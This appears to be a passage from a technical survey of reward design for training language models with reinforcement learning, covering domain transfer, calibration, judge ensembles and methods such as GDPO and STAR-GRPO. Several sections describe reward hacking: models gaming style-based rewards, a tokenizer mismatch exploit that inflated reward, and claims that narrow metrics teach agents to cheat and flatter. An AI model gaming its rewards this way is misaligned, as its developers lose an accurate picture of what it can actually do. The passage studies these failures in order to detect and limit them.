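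Developers can also change the mixture of training domains without changing the rewards. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) samples domains according to how much the model can learn from them and how much that learning helps in other domains.

### Which domains help one another

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 questions from each of six domains. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other domains. They needed training data from the specific domain to improve at logic puzzles, predicting the output of code, and answering questions about tables. The researchers suggest that pretraining data contains much more of the first three domains, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring out skills the models already have.

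Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles raised its score on MATH-500 by 18 to 26 points. On the logic test, training on logic added 77 points, while training on science added fewer than four. But the gains in mathematics are weak evidence of transfer, because training another Qwen model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21 points.

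Training order mattered too. Training on mathematics and then science gave accuracies of 83% in mathematics and 41% in science, while the reverse order gave 78% and 25%. In the reverse order, the later mathematics training lowered science accuracy by 12.9 points. Mixing the domains can avoid such losses. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95% on logic, compared with 88% for a model trained on logic alone, although its mathematics score was about two points lower than with mathematics alone.

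*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared training on one domain with training on five at once. The table shows some results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. LiveCodeBench v5 tests programming, IFBench tests how well a model follows instructions, and BFCL v3 tests the use of software tools.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on the benchmark's domain | Trained on all five domains |
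|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| IFBench | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

Mixed training matched or beat specialised training in every domain except programming. It ran for 1,000 steps, or roughly 200 per domain, while each specialised model trained for 400. Training on mathematics alone raised the science score to 58.5, more than training on science did. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) also found that training on mathematics improved science results and vice versa, while training on instructions or tool use changed results in other domains by at most two points. However, according to *To Mix or To Merge*, mixed training severely weakened the model's ability to verify the steps of a solution, a loss the benchmark scores do not show.

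Mixed training can also lead to lower final scores. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B scored lower in mathematics, chat and instruction following after mixed training than after specialised training, and slightly lower in programming. They found that consecutive updates can partly undo each other, as when one lowers the probability of a word and the next raises it. Their data included general chat, which *To Mix or To Merge* left out of its reinforcement learning, and this may explain some of the disagreement. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that chat and mathematics interfered when a model trained on one after the other. The model forgot part of the first domain and learned less from the second, especially when mathematics came first.

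### A different check for each task type

A developer can use a different check for each type of task instead of correcting one score. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared final answers with a key in four of their domains, ran programs against tests, and used a small verifier model for science, where a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Lv and colleagues scored rankings by how well they placed the most relevant items first, which gives imperfect rankings partial credit that a check for an exact match would not.

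Choosing the check is easy in training because each question comes from a labelled dataset. For users' questions, the developer needs a router, a program that identifies the task type and selects the check or calibration curve.

The harm from a routing error depends on which task goes to which scorer. If the router sends an essay to an exact-match checker, nearly every answer scores zero and the essay contributes nothing to training. If it sends a mathematics problem to a judge of persuasive writing, a fluent wrong answer may earn a high reward, which is more harmful.

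Fedorova and colleagues' results show that using the wrong calibration curve can be worse than using none. Qwen3-8B was right on only 21% of PopQA questions, so corrections fitted there give low probabilities. When the researchers applied PopQA's topic corrections to MMLU, the Brier score was 0.432, much worse than the 0.233 for the raw score. With MMLU's own corrections, it was 0.127. If misrouted questions are otherwise typical, a router that applied PopQA's corrections to more than about 35% of MMLU questions would do worse than no correction.

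Corrections based only on traces were safer, with a Brier score of 0.240 when transferred from PopQA to MMLU. When the task type is uncertain, a developer can also reduce the damage by averaging the curves, weighted by the router's probabilities. A router that reads only the question is safer, because if it also read the answer, training could teach the model to write answers that lead to a more lenient check.

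### Acemoglu's case for narrower models

The economist Daron Acemoglu wants to separate tasks more completely. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he argues that companies train models too hard on imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. Each round of training changes the weights of the whole model, so learning to score well on one task may distort its behaviour on others. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and thinks it may help explain the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, though he says the models are too opaque to know.

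Acemoglu proposes models confined to clearly defined domains, such as legal work, with simpler metrics that are harder to game. He thinks it would be more realistic to build specialised applications that use only some of a general model's abilities.

The experiments on training order partly support his concern, since later mathematics training damaged a model's science results. But they also suggest that training on the domains together could reduce this damage without separate models. A model trained only on law would lose any benefit from training on mathematics, science and programming. The experiments measured accuracy on benchmarks, not cheating or flattery, so they don't address his main charge.

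Sahoo and Shenk's legal model showed that a narrow domain and a simple metric don't guarantee safety. Its reward was easy to game, and legal work has no check as hard to game as a proof checker. Specialised applications built on a general model could keep the benefits of shared training while limiting what an agent can do if its training went wrong.

### Scarce answers and new tasks

Developers most need to correct a score on tasks that have no automatic check, but those tasks also have the fewest checked answers. A lawyer who spent 20 minutes on each would need more than 300 hours to check 1,000 legal analyses. Lv and colleagues had 7,908 training examples for exact-match questions but only 120 for summaries. Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept 3,600 of 232,000 science questions, filtering them more strictly than other subjects because the data and the verifier were less reliable.

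Expert checking also gets harder as models improve. Yang, Fu and colleagues point out that on tasks at or beyond expert level, people may need a model's help to find errors. Fedorova and colleagues suggest cautiously using a model judge when labels are missing. A curve fitted to a judge's labels predicts which answers the judge will accept, even if they are wrong.

A new type of task starts with no checked answers. The developer can borrow the curve from a similar task, but tasks on similar subjects may not produce similar errors. Trace features seem to transfer better. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on one benchmark and applied them to another, testing all 12 such pairings of four benchmarks. In 11 of them, trace groups alone did better than trace and topic groups together. All four benchmarks consist of factual or exam-style questions, so it is unclear whether this would hold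 for a business plan. Until enough checked answers exist, the safest choice is to send more of the new answers to a person.

### Over-optimising a recalibrated score

Even with plenty of checked answers, selection can break the calibration. Suppose half the questions in one task type are easy and half are hard. Every answer to an easy question scores 0.9 and is right. On hard questions, a spurious pattern gives one answer in ten a score of 0.9, and those answers are always wrong. Among ordinary answers scoring 0.9, about 91% are right, so the score looks well calibrated.

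With best-of-16 selection, 81% of the hard questions will have at least one answer that scores 0.9, and that answer will be selected. Only 55% of the selected answers with that score are right, although neither the model nor the scoring method has changed.

Training can do more damage, because it can make the spurious pattern more common. Trace-based corrections would be especially risky as rewards, because a model could raise its score by omitting signs of uncertainty from its trace. Fedorova and colleagues avoid this incentive by never using their corrected scores in training. A developer who selects or trains on a recalibrated score needs to check a fresh sample of the resulting outputs for each task type, and to repeat the check as optimisation continues.

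## Combining several signals

An answer key can't detect a lucky guess, model judges have biases, and, as Kaplan objected, prediction loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. Developers can instead combine several signals, which works best when their errors differ. With the wrong signals, or the wrong rule for combining them, a developer can end up worse off than with one good signal.

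### Averaging signals whose errors overlap

Suppose k judges grade the same answer, and each grade equals the answer's true quality plus an error. If every error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error in the average grade has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The variance of the summed errors is the sum of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error, ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k. Adding judges shrinks only the second term.

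| Number of judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² | σ² |
| 2 | 0.50σ² | 0.55σ² | 0.80σ² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.28σ² | 0.68σ² |
| 20 | 0.05σ² | 0.15σ² | 0.62σ² |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.10σ² | 0.60σ² |

Adding more judges never reduces the variance of their average error below ρσ², where σ² is the variance of each judge's error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges. At a correlation of 0.6, averaging five judges reduces the variance about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones. Shared biases contribute to ρ. For example, if every judge overrates long answers, their errors correlate.

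The overlap also limits how much averaging judges improves selection. In an earlier example, quality and noise each had a variance of 1, and the highest-scoring of 16 answers had an average quality of 1.25. Selecting by the average score of five such judges would raise this to 1.56 if ρ is 0.1, but only to 1.36 if ρ is 0.6. A score without noise would give 1.77.

The formula assumes that all the judges are equally good. If two judges make independent errors, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 4, the plain average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better judge alone. Giving the better judge 80% of the weight lowers the variance to 0.8. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5 or more, the noisier judge should get no positive weight.

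### How often models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies as judges may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

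A third dataset provides a value of ρ, which the percentages above do not. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and each model's error was its rating minus the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, averaging five models' ratings removes only 28% of the error variance, and averaging more models can never remove more than 35%. The true correlation may be lower, because any mistake in a human rating enters both models' errors and makes them look more alike.

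Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. On Helm, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy made more difference. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the expected rate of agreement on errors rose to about 74%. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Even so, the accurate models a developer would most like to combine tend to be those whose errors overlap most.

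Models also differ widely in accuracy, even within one subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% and the weakest scored 57.7%. A vote that counted every model equally would give the weak ones too much influence.

Adding a different kind of measure can also dilute a good one. Manrique and colleagues graded free-text answers for relevance to the question and for factual correctness. The two scores had a rank correlation of −0.46, so averaging them would partly cancel the information in the correctness score. By contrast, a rubric-based judge and human experts who graded blind both closely reproduced the ranking of models by correctness. Agreement between such different methods is better evidence than another vote among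 similar models.

### Five rules for combining two signals

Suppose a developer has two signals for the quality of a legal memo: a judge's grade for the argument, and the share of citations that a separate check confirms. Memo A gets a grade of 1.0 but has only 30% of its citations confirmed, while Memo B gets 0.7 and has 50% confirmed.

| Rule | Memo A | Memo B | Preferred memo |
|---|---|---|---|
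| Weighted sum, with half the weight on each signal | 0.65 | 0.60 | A |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.35 | B |
| Judge's grade, but 0 if fewer than 40% of citations hold up | 0 | 0.70 | B |
| Judge's grade × (1 − its excess over the citation score) | 0.30 | 0.56 | B |

Under the weighted sum, memo A's excellent grade outweighs its bad citations. The developer would have to put more than 60% of the weight on citations to reverse the ranking.

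Multiplying the signals makes this trade harder but still allows it. A memo with a grade of 1.0 and 40% of its citations confirmed would score 0.40 and beat memo B. Taking the minimum would reject that memo, but the minimum rises only when the weakest signal improves, and one mistaken low score can give a good answer a low overall score.

With a threshold, improving citations beyond 40% doesn't raise a model's score, and neither do small improvements below that level. The last rule weights the judge's score by the result of the citation check, so weak support lowers the combined score gradually. Both this rule and the minimum assume that 0.5 means the same thing on both scales, so the developer may first need to recalibrate the signals for each task type.

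A developer can also require an answer to pass every check. Suppose each of five checks rejects 5% of good answers and accepts 30% of bad ones. If the errors are independent, 0.24% of bad answers pass all five checks, but 23% of good answers fail at least one. If the checks always make the same mistakes, 30% of bad answers pass all five.

### Reward-model ensembles

Early attempts to limit over-optimisation by combining signals used ensembles of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023), cited in *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), used conservative objectives. Later work subtracted a penalty for uncertainty.

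One conservative score is the average minus the standard deviation. If five reward models score an answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, its average is 0.60 but its conservative score is only 0.23. An answer that scores 0.55 on all five has a conservative score of 0.55, so it ranks higher. A spurious pattern that raises the scores from three of the models is therefore no longer enough to put an answer ahead.

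If the pattern fools all five reward models, however, they all give 0.9 and there is no penalty. Tian and colleagues prove more generally that when an exploit raises every score by the same amount, no test based on disagreement can detect it, because the differences between the scores stay the same. Ensembles can therefore reduce over-optimisation but not end it. Training may even increase the share of errors that fool every reward model, because the model stops producing answers that fool only some of them.

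### Normalising each reward separately

In reinforcement learning, developers usually add the rewards together and normalise the total with GRPO. *GDPO* shows how this can erase differences between totals. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one point, their advantages are −1 and 1. The advantages are the same if the better answer earns both points, so training reinforces it no more strongly for passing both checks than for passing one.

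GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. Passing one check gives advantages of −1 and 1, and passing both gives −2 and 2. Finally, it rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions, which keeps their size stable as rewards are added but preserves these differences.

Normalising only the total also lets the reward with the largest spread dominate. *Decomposer* (2026) gives this as a reason for applying GDPO to a model that converts music into programs. In one of the original GDPO experiments, on calling software tools, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table shows the results of both methods for four invented answers, before the final rescaling.

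| Answer | Correctness | Format | Advantage when normalising the total | Advantage when normalising separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good format | 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Right, bad format | 3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, good format | −3 | 1 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, bad format | −3 | 0 | −1.15 | −2 |

Normalising each signal separately makes format count as much as correctness, so a tidy wrong answer scores the same as an untidy right one. In this example the developer may well have wanted correctness to count for more. Doubling the weight of correctness after normalisation would rank the right answer higher again, giving it an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer an advantage of −1.

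Weights may not be enough, though. *GDPO* found that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easier one whatever the weights. Counting the easier goal's reward only when the harder goal's reward reached a threshold worked better.

GDPO did better than GRPO in tool use, mathematics and programming. On AIME problems, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 2.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and it kept more responses short. In one mathematics run, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO. GRPO would also distinguish one point from two if it didn't divide by the standard deviation, but a model trained that way never learned the format reliably in the tool-use experiment.

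### When extra rewards lower accuracy

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, compared four rewards for medical reasoning. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Each question was based on a chain of these links, so a program could check whether the model's reasoning mentioned the right concepts. The rewards were:

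- Correct answer: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Path alignment: the share of the chain's concepts that appear in the trace, with a bonus for mentioning at least two and a penalty for repetition.
- Similarity: the overlap in vocabulary with a trace written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- Thinking quality: points for writing more than 20 characters, using words such as "first" and "therefore", and numbering the steps.

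They first trained Qwen3-8B on worked examples, then applied GRPO with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on 3,675 test questions.

| Rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (worked examples only) | 70.86% |
| Correct answer | 79.46% |
| Path alignment | 79.29% |
| Correct answer and path alignment | 68.03% |
| The same two, with a penalty for wrong answers | 82.20% |
| All four, without the penalty | 55.21% |

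The best pair of rewards beat either one alone, but using all four together did much worse than using no reinforcement learning. Kansal and Jha suggest that the rewards pulled training in conflicting directions or led to reward hacking. The thinking-quality reward was especially easy to hack. If the rewards were simply added, a wrong answer with numbered steps and the right connecting words could make up for the point it lost on correctness.

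The extra rewards may not explain the whole collapse. The run with all four used the correctness reward without the penalty, so it is fairer to compare it with the 68.03% that correctness alone reached without the penalty than with the 82.20% it reached with the penalty. The 14-point difference between those two scores is hard to explain. The penalty version gave 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which widens the gap between them only from 1 to 1.1. GRPO responds to differences in reward between answers, so such a small change shouldn't raise accuracy that much. Unstable training could account for some of the difference. In a separate test on 10,000 questions without the worked examples, all four rewards together did slightly better than correctness alone, at 68.44% compared with 67.56%.

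Qiu and colleagues raised the accuracy of their judge of answers about images from 72.2% to 75.2% on VL-RewardBench by rewarding it for rubrics that also worked for a second model. When they averaged the rewards from two or three such models, the best combination reached only 62.7%.

They attribute the drop to disagreement between the second models, which they say made the reward close to random noise. But averaging two models' errors can't produce more variance than the noisier model has alone, and both models in the best combination had helped when used alone. Disagreement therefore doesn't seem enough to explain a score more than nine points below the one with no second model, and something else may have gone wrong in training. A developer can't assume that two signals that help separately will also help when combined.

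The same experiments are also evidence against preferring thresholds in general. The judge earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus 1 or −1 for its rubric, so a good rubric could exactly offset a wrong verdict. Seven schemes that made the verdict reward depend on the rubric result all did worse than simply adding the two rewards. The result likely differs from GDPO's because a rubric that leads another model to the right verdict usually leads the judge there too, whereas a model can keep an answer short without getting it right.

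### Screening rewards for ease of gaming

In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) screened possible rewards before training. They wanted to improve abductive reasoning, which means finding the explanation that best fits the evidence, as in a medical diagnosis. For each of seven measures of a reasoning trace, they asked whether it suited all their training tasks and how easily a model could raise it by changing its style.

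The two measures that passed were evidence coverage, which is the share of details in the question that the trace connects to its explanation, and directionality, which is whether the reasoning in the trace goes from the evidence to the explanation instead of the other way round. Counts of backtracking and expressions of uncertainty failed because a model could add fake corrections or hedge everything. The paper doesn't describe an experiment behind these risk ratings, so they are better read as informed judgement.

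The final reward was the average of correctness, coverage and directionality. The table shows average accuracy on 11 tasks not used in training.

| Rewards | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 43.9% | 46.8% |
| Correctness | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Correctness and coverage | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and directionality | 50.2% | 50.7% |
| All three | 52.1% | 54.1% |

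Each extra reward added half a point or less by itself, but together they added 2.2 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Taking a plain average could have rewarded wrong answers over right ones, since a wrong answer with perfect marks for coverage and directionality scores 0.67, while a right answer with no marks for either scores 0.33. The model apparently didn't exploit this enough to reduce accuracy, perhaps because the measures were hard to fake or because training was fairly short, at five passes through 2,400 examples. Longer training might produce a different result.

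### Using one judge to decide how far to trust another

In STAR-GRPO, the second signal never becomes part of the target. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini with a rubric as the training judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the two grades determined how much each answer could influence training:

weight = e^(−2 × max(0, gap/0.1 − 1.645))

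The gap is the training judge's score minus the second judge's. An answer keeps its full weight of 1 until the gap reaches about 0.16. The weight then falls to 0.49 at a gap of 0.2 and to 0.07 at a gap of 0.3. If the second judge gives the higher score, the weight stays at 1.

The weighting has to happen before normalisation. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the 1 is suspicious. Ordinary GRPO gives the other three answers an advantage of about −0.58 each, because the high score raised the group average. Discounting the suspicious answer afterwards doesn't undo this. STAR-GRPO gives that answer less weight in the group's centre, which removes most of the penalty on the other answers. It also shrinks all the advantages when the whole group looks unreliable.

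A third judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took no part in training and graded the results on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.5640 | 0.5492 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.2706 | 0.3174 |
| Gap between the two | 0.2935 | 0.2318 |
| Share of rubric items that only the training judge credited | 24.6% | 22.0% |

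STAR-GRPO scored lower than GRPO with the training judge and higher with the independent one, which suggests that it reduced over-optimisation, though a sizeable gap remained between the two judges' scores. All three judges are language models, so they may share errors, and both judges in the table used the same rubric. Because GRPO used the training judge alone, the comparison can't show whether setting trust in this way works better than averaging the two judges' scores.

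The second signal can come from the same reward model. In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues studied an exploit in which the answer's token numbers go directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary, so the model reads different text from what a person would see. With ordinary GRPO, the reward rose from −1.9 to 9.6 while responses grew to the maximum length. The same reward model also graded the properly converted text, and the gap between the two scores exposed the exploit. Training on the score for the converted text raised that score from 3.1 to 4.9.

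### Keeping a measure out of training

A signal not used in training is useful because the model gets no reward for exploiting its particular flaws. It can therefore provide the separate check that early stopping needs. The check can still fail if it shares flaws with the reward, so human experts or real outcomes make better checks than another similar model.

Even a measure that would make a bad reward can serve as a check. Salimi and colleagues kept five of their seven trace measures out of the reward, including the easily gamed counts of backtracking and uncertainty. In the DeepSeek model, all five increased after training. Backtracking, for example, rose from 0.69 to 1.09 instances per trace, and ruling out a rival explanation rose from 0.79 to 1.29. Training did not directly reward faking these behaviours. But the measures are counts per trace, so they could also have risen because the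 traces became longer. A language model did the counting, and Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that using such judges for both training and evaluation risks circularity.

A developer can also make a check less reliable without training on it, by using it to choose between model designs. Keeping whichever of 16 designs scores best on the check is best-of-n selection applied to designs instead of answers. Suppose 20 designs all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the developer tests each on 1,247 questions, the size of VL-RewardBench. If the measurement errors are independent, the top design will appear to be about 77.3% accurate. With 100 designs, the figure is about 78.1%. Testing every design on the same questions correlates the errors and reduces the effect. A more serious danger is that one design scores well because it happens to exploit a flaw in the check.

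Qiu and colleagues ran some of this risk because they could not directly measure the quality of the second model that tested the rubrics. Instead, they trained it on four different amounts of data and compared the final results on the same benchmarks they reported. The version trained on 5,000 examples did best on VL-RewardBench, by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points. Its score is probably slightly too high, but choosing among four versions can explain only a small part of their judge's lead over weaker judges.

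Retraining until a model passes has the same effect. If a check misses a bad model 10% of the time and its errors are independent, a developer who tries ten bad models has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

A developer can keep a check reliable by limiting how often it influences decisions. One set of questions can guide design choices, while another stays unused until the design is final. Salimi and colleagues excluded their evaluation datasets from both training and model selection. Tian and colleagues compared their methods at the latest checkpoint for which both had the required results, rather than at the checkpoint the independent judge scored highest. If the final test leads to more changes, the developer needs new questions for the next final test.
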